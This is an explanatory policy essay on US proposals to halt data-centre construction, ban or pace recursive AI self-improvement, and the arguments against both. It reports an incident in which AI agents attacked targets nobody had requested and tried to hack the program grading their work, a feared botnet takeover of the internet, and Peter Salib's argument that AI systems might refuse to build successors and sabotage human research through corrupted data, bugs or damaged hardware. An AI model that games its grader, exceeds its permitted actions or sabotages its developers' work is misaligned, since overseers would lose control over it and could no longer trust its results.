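A large data centre may need new power stations, transmission lines and transformers. The utility pays for them first and then, with a regulator's permission, recovers the money from its customers over many years. Suppose the equipment for one data centre adds $200 million a year to a utility's costs, and the data centre pays 60 per cent of that. If a million households pay the rest, each pays an extra $80 a year. They could owe more if the data centre closed early or used less power than its owner predicted.

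The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, points out in its policy paper *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* that a data centre in one town can raise bills throughout a utility's service area. A town that refuses a project may therefore still pay for it if the developer builds in a neighbouring town. The institute also describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it still affected people who shared the same air and water. This is a good argument for a national halt rather than a collection of local ones, which have had mixed results so far.

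Pallone says that data centres' electricity use doubled between 2017 and 2023 and could exceed 15 per cent of American demand by 2030. But higher demand does not always raise bills, since new customers also help to pay for the existing grid. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found "little evidence" that data centres were affecting rates in most areas of the country, according to East Idaho News' *Data center battles started in the states. Now it's Congress under siege*. This weakens the claim that data centres have already made electricity more expensive nationwide, but it does not rule out large increases in a few places, or later increases as utilities build to meet rising demand.

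Besides the cost, residents object to noise, polluted air and the loss of land and water. Many also dislike that local officials sometimes sign non-disclosure agreements before the public hears about a project. In August Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, met residents near the site of a planned OpenAI data centre and then called for a statewide halt to construction. Newsweek reports that Warnock would let projects proceed only if they did not raise water or electricity bills, pollute the air or water, or make excessive noise. He would also rule out non-disclosure agreements and unusually generous deals for developers.

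Counties have a reason to bid for data centres, which bring jobs, investment and tax revenue. A developer can ask several counties for tax breaks and choose the best offer. Each county may give away more than it would like because it fears losing the project to a neighbour, much as an AI company may race because it fears its rivals. A national halt would stop the bidding while legislators set common terms.

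Supporters could ask for those terms without a halt, and many politicians do. The best reason to stop construction first is that some mistakes are hard to correct. A later law can change what a data centre pays for electricity, but it cannot easily move the building away from people's houses or remove a power line that a utility has already built.

### The AI-safety case

The Senate bill begins with ten reasons unchecked AI might be catastrophic. Only one is about a particular data centre, Meta's in Louisiana, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. The others are mostly predictions about lost jobs, surveillance and the future of humanity, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out".

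For people with these fears, data centres are convenient to regulate. A company can hide an experiment among thousands of other computing jobs much more easily than it can hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city. Under a construction halt, regulators also would not have to decide how much AI assistance turns ordinary research into recursive self-improvement. The halt would apply to every developer in the United States, so a company that wanted to slow down could do so without its domestic rivals building larger data centres.

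A halt is meant to give Congress more time to write rules for each new generation of models. Companies may take longer to develop each generation if they cannot add computing power as quickly. The length of the delay depends on how much they can achieve with better methods and the machines they already own.

A halt could also change who benefits when Congress does nothing. Companies can now keep building while legislators argue, so an AI company that dislikes regulation has little reason to hurry them. Under a moratorium, a company that expected a new data centre to earn $2 billion a year would lose that income every year until Congress passed a law, so it would have a strong reason to help Congress agree on one.

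This is probably the best argument for stopping construction before the rules exist. But the company would also have a reason to lobby for repeal, which would let it build without accepting any new rules. The plan works only if enough legislators refuse to end the halt until the rules are in place. Pallone could use the threat of a moratorium in a similar way, though companies will discount the threat if they think a moratorium has no chance of becoming law.

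Some of the sponsors also use "safety" to mean more than the survival of humanity. In her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez mentions immigration authorities who use AI for surveillance and people who use it to make sexual images of women and children. These harms come from existing models, so a halt on new data centres would do little about them directly. The sponsors include them in the case for the bill because they want Congress to regulate AI more generally before construction resumes.

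### Where the two motives call for different rules

The motives conflict most clearly over when construction should resume. If Congress made data centres pay for all their electricity and grid equipment, Hawley's condition would be close to met. That law would not address the fear of superintelligence, because developers could still train the same models on the same chips at a somewhat higher price. If Congress instead required federal approval of every new model but left electricity rates alone, a resident with a rising bill would still want the halt.

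The Sanders bill requires both kinds of law, along with protections for workers, so each group has a reason to support the other's demands. But the longer list of requirements makes the halt harder to end and gives opponents more to object to.

Sites with their own power plants are another point of conflict. In February 2026 Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act, which would make data centres find their own source of power. Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, reports that the act would stop new facilities of 20 megawatts or more from connecting to the grid. A site that complied would add little to other customers' bills, so anyone concerned only about those bills could reasonably support exempting it from a moratorium.

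Exempting data centres that generate their own power would defeat the purpose of a halt meant to slow AI, because a chip does the same work whatever its power source. Developers might even build faster if they did not have to wait for a grid connection. The exemption could also divide local residents, since a gas-fired plant beside the data centre may keep electricity bills from rising across the region but add noise and air pollution for the people next door.

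Replacing old chips with newer ones can add computing power without using more electricity, so the neighbours may notice no difference. A halt meant to address local concerns could allow this, but one meant to stop AI progress would have to forbid it. Similarly, a data centre built abroad instead of in Georgia doesn't affect Georgia's water or electricity, but it can still train a frontier model. The export ban in the Sanders bill therefore makes sense mainly as a measure to slow AI.

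### What the midterm elections showed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and data centres were a prominent issue in many races. Edwards reports that voters in ten states considered 41 ballot measures on data centres and supported some form of restriction or ban in all but one. After the election, Sanders wrote on X that a majority of Americans want a moratorium.

Forty results out of 41 are strong evidence that opposition can win a vote. They are weaker evidence for Sanders's claim about the whole country, because campaigners tend to put measures on the ballot where many people already object. The results also don't show whether voters who backed a restriction would back a complete halt, or whether those who opposed a data centre wanted to slow AI or avoid a higher electricity bill.

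Newsweek found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data-centre development were the most likely to lose their seats. But many Republicans lost that month for other reasons, and the Trump administration has supported construction, so the issue's effect is hard to separate from the national swing.

The results in Texas and Michigan also suggest that backing a halt was not enough for a Republican to win. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced a pause on project approvals in September and still lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa. Hinojosa had promised an immediate moratorium and predicted that Abbott would lift his own after the election, which he did (Hawking 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*). In Michigan, the Republican Senate candidate Mike Rogers also backed a moratorium and lost.

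### Opposition in both parties

Before the elections, few members of Congress supported a moratorium on data-centre construction (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). Pallone's endorsement in June surprised other members and divided the Democrats. Kathy Castor of Florida, the party's leader on the energy subcommittee, disagreed with him, according to Techstrong.it.

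Republican leaders are more firmly opposed. Gary Palmer of Alabama, who sits on the same subcommittee, said a moratorium "would be suicidal for the country". Patteson and Merino (2026) report in *Daily on Energy* that Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the full committee, remained opposed after the elections. But not every Republican who opposes a halt wants to help the industry. Thomas Massie of Kentucky objected to a Republican bill that would have protected data-centre permits during legal challenges to environmental reviews, arguing that "no industry deserves special treatment under the law" (E&E News, *Republicans split on how to legislate on data centers*).

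Roger Marshall of Kansas, another Republican senator, has said he would support local moratoriums. This fits more easily with his party's usual preference for local control and does not commit him to a federal halt.

Members of both parties agree more readily that data centres should pay their own costs. In July Guthrie's committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act by 52 votes to 0. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026) says the bill would make state regulators "consider" a strategy for charging data centres. Regulators could still reject the strategy. President Trump had said he would sign the bill, but Senate Democrats later blocked it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless".

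Some Democrats prefer the GRID Savings Act, which would make data centres needing at least 150 megawatts pay the grid costs they cause. Such a law could remove much of the local case for a halt. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability is not the same as one "prepared to halt construction nationally". If Congress settles the dispute over electricity bills separately, people who want a halt for AI-safety reasons may lose many allies before any rules on AI are in place.

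Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects Democrats to propose a moratorium again in the new Congress but told Edwards it is unclear how far it will get. Committee chairs such as Pallone will be able to hold hearings and bring bills to a vote. To become law, those bills will still need some Republican support in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

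## The case for pacing and inspection instead of a ban

Some people who fear recursive self-improvement would rather slow it down and inspect it than ban it. They would let companies keep automating research under limits that outsiders can check. The most detailed plan of this kind comes from Anthropic, which would benefit from rules that let it keep building models.

### An option to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American reported as a call for leading AI companies to be ready to slow down. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, to give society time to adapt and help alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, keep up. Anthropic did not pause. It expected to pause only if other developers at or near the frontier did too, and if each could verify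 that the others had.

Anthropic thinks that one company pausing alone would mostly change which company leads. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months. The rival catches up halfway through the pause and then takes the lead, so the pause delays frontier progress by three months. The careful developer ends up three months behind, and the most advanced model may now belong to a company with weaker safeguards.

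A pause that avoided this would have to include several well-funded companies in more than one country. They would need to agree beforehand on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as evidence that rivals can verify each other's compliance. But it adds that such arrangements took decades to build and that there is less time to build one for AI.

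### Amodei's change of mind

Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building AI. The second was the July incident at OpenAI, in which agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

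Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to reveal much about deception or cheating. Today's models show such faults, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good reason to want more time, but it supports a complete pause at least as well as a slowdown, because the models researchers need to study already exist.

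The case against a complete pause therefore depends on Amodei's other beliefs. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

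The September plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

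### Evaluators with an employee's access

A company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, so an evaluator who sees only the finished model may arrive too late. Amodei wants evaluators such as METR to work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. They would report incidents, examine how the company trains its models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

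Anthropic has given outside evaluators permanent access to the company, and they may publish what they find, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). By the end of November, the evaluators had started work and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. OpenAI also backed a bipartisan House plan that would require the largest companies to have outside safety assessors working inside them. *The Week AI Asked Itself to Slow Down, and Nobody Did* (Parekh, 2026) describes this as the first federal mandate that OpenAI has supported.

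Evaluators cannot stop a company merely by finding a problem, but they could tell the public and Congress whether its reassurances are true.

### A legal speed limit

Amodei's second essay also proposes letting the government block a release, training run or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Under the federal law he outlines, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits.

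These powers are similar to the licensing system in Khanna's proposed bill. The main difference is what happens when nobody knows whether the research is safe. Khanna's ban would keep self-improvement illegal until an agency approved it, while Amodei's law would let it continue until an agency found an unacceptable risk. Evidence about future models will often be inconclusive, so this choice of default could matter more than the powers themselves.

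The outline also contains a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its own successor without human understanding, and that this may become possible soon. To keep companies from reaching that point, he suggests requiring them to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after each significant advance before using the new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could later make the wait much longer.

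The wait limits how many times a year a company can use one model to help build the next. If model A helps to build model B, the company has to wait before B can help to build model C. A 90-day wait allows about four such steps a year and a 60-day wait about six, however fast the research goes. The rule would therefore have more effect if progress accelerated. Dean Ball (2026), in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, writes that even on a cautious view, automated research might produce noticeably better models every one or two months. With a 90-day wait, researchers would then always be using a model at least one generation old.

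A company could get around the rule by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as "significantly greater capabilities". It might also describe work on its next model as safety research or product development. The speed limit is more precise than a ban on "self-improvement", but regulators would still have to decide which uses of a model improve its successors.

Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI R&D by a median of about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland calls the assumptions generous because they have the rule start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. A rule with a loophole for small improvements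 would presumably cause a shorter delay.

### Anthropic's shorter wait and six-week delay

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors to keep releasing models. A two-week wait would still allow up to 26 rounds of self-improvement a year. Lifland estimates that a two-week wait throughout the period of rapid automation would delay full automation of AI R&D by about two weeks and the white-collar milestone by about four weeks.

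The company has also delayed pretraining of its next model, the stage in which it learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will use the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior capabilities leaders, to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months.

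The AI Futures Project estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The project adds a policy to a computer model of AI progress and measures how far the dates of future milestones move. Because nobody knows how quickly automated research will speed up progress, it runs the model over a wide range of possible futures and reports the median result. Lifland thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low.

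A six-week delay can shrink to a few days because Anthropic is continuing its research. Its staff and AI agents can keep testing ideas on smaller models and use whatever works in the January run. That run may then produce a better model than the November run would have, which makes up for part of the lost time. If algorithmic progress has dominated recent capability gains, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December, holding back one large run matters less than it seems to.

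Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate. A six-week delay would halve a company's three-month lead even if it barely delayed the arrival of dangerous AI, which is a good argument for making its rivals slow down too. Lifland's estimate also leaves out any benefit from better security. If the extra weeks prevent someone from stealing the model, they will be worth more than a three-day delay.

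### Permission to slow down together

Companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Agreeing to delay better models resembles manufacturers agreeing to limit production. A company that slows down on its own, as Anthropic has done, takes less legal risk. Amodei therefore asked for a safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that coordinate their pace for safety reasons.

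The leaders of several rivals, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, quickly endorsed the idea of slowing down. Within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to do so. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs say the slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions, but *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

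The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because outsiders could find it hard to tell an honest safety agreement from a cartel. If the leading companies agreed not to train better models for a year, each could keep charging for its existing model without fear that a rival would make it obsolete.

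It is also unclear whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow cooperation on safety from collusion. If it can, companies could probably share test results and incident reports now, though agreeing to limit the pace of development would still carry more legal risk. Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by imposing the same waiting period on everyone, because companies would then not need to agree on one among themselves. The plaintiffs' own distinction between private agreements and public regulation supports this approach.

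### Transparency with independent checks

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, would give the government a smaller role than Amodei would. Ball thinks automated research could bring anything from a sharp acceleration to superintelligence within months or a couple of years. Because of that uncertainty, he doubts that officials could design good safety standards and thinks an attempt would probably make companies' practices worse. He would leave technical decisions to the companies but have independent experts verify their claims.

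Two state laws already supply part of this. California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act require large AI developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their most powerful models. Ball stresses that both laws include risks from internal use, so they also cover models a developer has not released. Both also mention loss of control over such models. California's law also requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of how they assess the risks from internal use.

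Neither law forbids companies from automating their research or prescribes particular safeguards. Companies write their own safety plans, and neither law provides for routine checks that they follow them. Early public drafts of both bills required audits, but legislators removed the requirement. The drafts had not settled who would do the audits or what qualifications auditors would need, and Ball thinks the removal was probably for the better.

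Early in 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it said had helped to build itself. Within 24 hours, a safety group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's safety policy was ambiguous in places, and no trusted body existed to interpret it, so the two sides argued online.

Ball compares the situation to a country that makes companies publish their accounts but has no auditors. He proposes private verification organisations under federal supervision. They would check whether AI companies do what they promise, and would report to the public and the government. An insurer could require such checks before covering a company, so the system could begin without a new law. Ball estimates that financial audits cost listed companies less than 0.1 per cent of revenue on average, though checking AI research may be harder.

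Ball admits that verifiers might become too close to the industry, and that verification might burden new companies or become a box-ticking exercise. He also discloses a small stake in a company that works on AI insurance, which might gain from his proposal. A more basic weakness is that an auditor can only hold a company to its own promises, so a company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less.

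### Making companies share their internal models

Another proposal, internal model transparency, would require a company to offer a model to researchers at rival companies once it started using that model internally. This would change what companies gain from self-improvement, because a better research model would no longer be a private advantage.

Suppose Anthropic has the best model for writing code and Google DeepMind has better data for scientific work. At present, Anthropic can use its model to speed up its research until it overtakes DeepMind in science too. If DeepMind's researchers could use the same model, they could combine it with their own data and stay ahead in science. Each company would have less reason to invest in automating AI research and more reason to let a rival pay for it. With such access, competitors could also test each other's internal models for dangerous behaviour.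 The OpenAI agents that caused the July incident ran on a model the company had kept for internal research.

The proposal is attractive because regulators would not have to judge whether a model is safe. They would have to make sure that companies did not offer rivals a weakened model or charge them an absurd price. Companies would still want excellent coding models because customers pay a lot for them. But in the short term the rule would probably speed up AI progress overall by helping weaker companies catch up. A larger group of leading companies might then find it harder to agree on a slowdown.

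The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a variant in June 2026 (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Under it, the company with the top-ranked model could not use that model for frontier AI research, but everyone else could. Howard said the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. This does not follow, because the second-placed company could use the top-ranked model to build a better one. The lead would change more often, but progress might continue.

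Howard was mainly challenging Anthropic. That month the company had announced hidden limits on how much its Fable 5 model would help outsiders with frontier AI development, while its own researchers could use its best model for that work. Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement and would rather open it to as many people as possible. He proposed the rule as one that a leading company should accept if it sincerely wanted a slowdown.

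### Whether competitors will keep to the limits

Supporters of a ban reply that companies will abandon any limit that threatens their position in the race. Anthropic is a good example because it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and no law prevented it from doing so. Seven months later its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the public should let the industry police itself when Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell its shares.

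Some people inside the companies share part of this worry. About 1,400 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter saying that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of the leading companies could in theory slow its own work at any time.

Amodei answers that responsible companies can lead others to improve their safety practices. He says that when job candidates tell a rival they chose Anthropic because of some safety practice, the rival soon becomes more interested in it. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race as well. Outside evaluators have spread roughly as Amodei describes, and both OpenAI and the White House support them. They are much less of a burden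 on a company than a long pause would be, so their popularity is weak evidence that rivals would copy a more demanding commitment.

A better answer is that pacing can be made compulsory. Amodei is asking Congress for binding rules, and a mandatory waiting period would apply to a reluctant company just as a ban would. The February reversal therefore supports legislation, but not a ban in particular. Until Congress passes either kind of law, only voluntary measures can operate at the federal level. Embedded evaluators are already at work, while a ban is unlikely before 2029.

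Lifland's objection is harder to answer, because it would apply even if every company obeyed. Lifland wants to pause AI R&D as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown with China, because the AI Futures Project thinks it will take many years to make superintelligence safe with high confidence. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). A domestic slowdown of even one year could use up that lead, and Lifland estimates that the proposed 60-to-90-day wait would gain only two to five months.

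## The case against bans and halts

Some people would oppose a ban on recursive self-improvement, or a halt to data-centre construction, even if governments could enforce it perfectly. Some think the danger is too unlikely to justify either measure. Others take the danger more seriously but think a ban would cost too much, help China, or give too much power to officials and to the companies that survive it.

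### The odds of an intelligence explosion

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50 per cent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published their discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, on 27 November 2026.

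Erdil mainly doubts the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI systems with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data could keep finding better methods until they had made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. This self-improvement would have to continue while software became many orders of magnitude more efficient, and Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that it would. The published estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are based on past research. Even if r is above 1 today, it may not stay there after a thousandfold improvement, because the easier ideas may have run out.

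Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. He also expects current weaknesses, such as needing enormous amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly. Unless AI companies slow down substantially, he thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned systems within a couple of years.

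Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, in April 2025, he expected AI that could do everything a remote worker does by around 2045. Full automation sounds at least as demanding, so even this sceptic's forecast has probably become earlier.

The gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo may matter less for policy than it seems. If an intelligence explosion had a one in four chance of ending in catastrophe, Erdil's 20 per cent odds of an explosion before 2029 would imply a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and odds of 50 per cent would imply 12.5 per cent. Few people would board an aircraft with either risk of crashing. Patel reports that both men consider the difference fairly small and agree that society needs a plan in either case.

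Erdil nevertheless thinks it is too early to pause. The episode's promotional line suggests one reason: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that most voters didn't understand might collapse before it achieved much, and it could discredit a later attempt. But waiting for clearer evidence is safe only if the evidence arrives in time. Congress is unlikely to pass a ban before 2029, so the years the two men disagree about most may be over before any ban takes effect.

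The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, thinks the competitive culture of the leading companies and San Francisco's AI scene amplifies any concern about AI. He recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted, and says the step from the July incident at OpenAI to human extinction "feels very religious". This is a good reason to discount precise dates from insiders, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because anxious people can still be right and the July incident did happen.

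### What the tests leave out

The writer Eryk Salvaggio questions the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before relies partly on benchmarks, standard tests for AI models. Salvaggio points out that a computer can usually mark the answers, and that companies train models for this kind of task. Training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. Scores in coding and mathematics can therefore rise quickly without similar progress in choosing a research question or recognising a dead end.

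Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, supposedly because it might help competitors. The company was about to go public. Because of the redactions, readers outside METR have to take an important part of the estimate on trust.

Another criticism is that AI agents working together are often copies of one model, so they may converge on the same ideas. Salvaggio compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks into noise. In a July 2026 experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents received research questions from unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at the research. They used feedback poorly and persisted with approaches that were obviously not working.

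Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that AI research has many measures of success that a computer can check. One is how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. Others could be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. A method that helps with one measure often helps with others. The transformer, for example, was first developed to improve translation and is now the design behind today's language models.

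Patel also answers the objection that progress depends on good data, which AI systems might be unable to supply. He paid for a study of models trained on public datasets from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs, but the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in other fields, so a system that automated their job could presumably do it too.

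Patel's reply makes rapid progress on well-measured parts of AI research plausible, but someone still has to choose the measure and notice when a system exploits the measure's flaws, and for now people can do this. A company could automate most of its experiments while its researchers chose the problems, and its research might speed up a great deal without ever becoming fully autonomous. Salvaggio's critique is therefore stronger against predictions that people will soon be unnecessary than against the claim that AI is already accelerating research.

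### Whether AI systems would improve themselves

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib takes the usual argument that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals would threaten people and applies it to AI systems themselves. If a system built a more capable successor with different goals, the successor might compete with it for resources or destroy it. Salib's premises are that such a system would have reason to fear its successor, that it would probably recognise the danger before it could build one safely, and that AI systems could jointly resist the pressure to improve.

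To support the first premise, Salib has to explain why a system could not simply copy its goal into its successor. Training can produce goals that differ from the ones the designers intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys, so each key the program collected let it open another chest. When the researchers then supplied twice as many keys as chests, the program still gathered every key before opening the last chest. In a large model, goals acquired this way would be scattered across billions of parameters, and a system that could not read its own goals could not reliably pass them on.

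The second premise concerns the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: recognising the danger of improving AI, improving it, and aligning a successor with their own goals. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest, because most people can understand it, while only a few can improve the best AI and nobody has solved alignment. If AI systems acquire the abilities from easiest to hardest, they will decline to build successors until they have solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress would then level off for a time around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

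In three of the other orders, AI systems learn to align their successors before they can improve themselves. They could then safely improve as fast as possible, which sounds worse for people. But Salib argues that these orders are likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. In that case people, who can already improve AI, would probably solve alignment soon too.

The third premise is that AI systems would avoid an arms race more easily than people do. They might show one another their code, or predict what exact copies of themselves would do. Only a few systems might be capable of self-improvement at first, which would also make agreement easier.

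Salib's conclusion needs all three premises. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, there would be only about a 50 per cent chance that all three were. The first is doubtful for a system that has no lasting goals of its own, or that does not resist being replaced. Such a system might help to design its successor as readily as it does any other task. As for the second, GPT-4 could explain the danger in 2024, but being able to explain a danger does not mean that a model will refuse to work because of it. Models have since taken on much more of the research at the leading companies, and progress has apparently accelerated.

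Companies' automation of their AI research does not directly refute Salib's argument, because people still direct the research. In a footnote, Salib excludes AI tools that humans use to improve AI, which he calls "a serious danger". Companies are automating their research this way, so his argument gives little reason to oppose a ban on it.

The third premise is even less reassuring. Salib suggests that AI systems might also stop people from building better AI by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. A company whose models did this would already have lost control of them. Salib himself says the argument does not count against careful regulation. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, October 2026) proposes a way for the United States to get a mutual agreement to slow down.

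### Medicine, science and growth

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, argues that a ban would give up the benefits of more capable AI. In a statement responding to the announcement of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (ITIF, 2026), he says such AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and reduce costs for American families. He calls the benefits "already tangible" and says many of the worst risks "remain speculative". He would continue safety research and testing alongside development.

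Comparing AI's tangible benefits with its speculative risks is uneven, because the tangible benefits come from models that already exist. A pause would mainly sacrifice the benefits of future models, and those are as speculative as the future risks. They could still be very large. If a pause delayed a cure by two years, for example, patients who died in that time would never benefit from it.

Castro gives no figures, but a simple example shows what an estimate would have to assume. Suppose more capable AI would add half a percentage point a year to growth in a $30 trillion economy. If a ban delayed this by one year, the economy would be about 0.5 per cent smaller in every later year, a loss of $150 billion a year at today's size. If businesses could get half of the extra growth from existing models, the loss would be $75 billion. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed half a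 point and on how much of it needs new models.

A similar calculation in lives helps to explain why supporters of a ban can accept large losses from delay. Suppose delaying new medicines by a year would lead to a million deaths, and an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. If only lives are counted, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000. If that chance is 5 per cent, as in the example based on Erdil's odds, the delay has to remove just over one four-hundredth of the risk.

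The calculation is less favourable to a permanent ban on superintelligence, because the losses continue for as long as the ban does. The calculation also fails if the ban does not reduce the risk at all. Castro says the bill would do "nothing to eliminate the underlying risks" because China would continue. The objection about losses is therefore much stronger when combined with the one about China.

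A halt on data-centre construction would probably reduce the medical benefits of AI more than a ban limited to recursive self-improvement would. Under the ban, hospitals and laboratories could use existing models as much as they liked. A halt would limit the computing capacity available to everyone. If demand kept growing, prices would rise, and a hospital might have to compete for computing time with an AI company's own research agents.

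### The American lead

Castro also says the Sanders bill would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage", which is close to the Trump administration's main objection. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, he also thought winning would help deal with the risks. Trump said "we can put guardrails" but also said unnamed "negative forces" were warning about things that would not happen. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also wanted some safety measures but said losing the edge to China would threaten national security.

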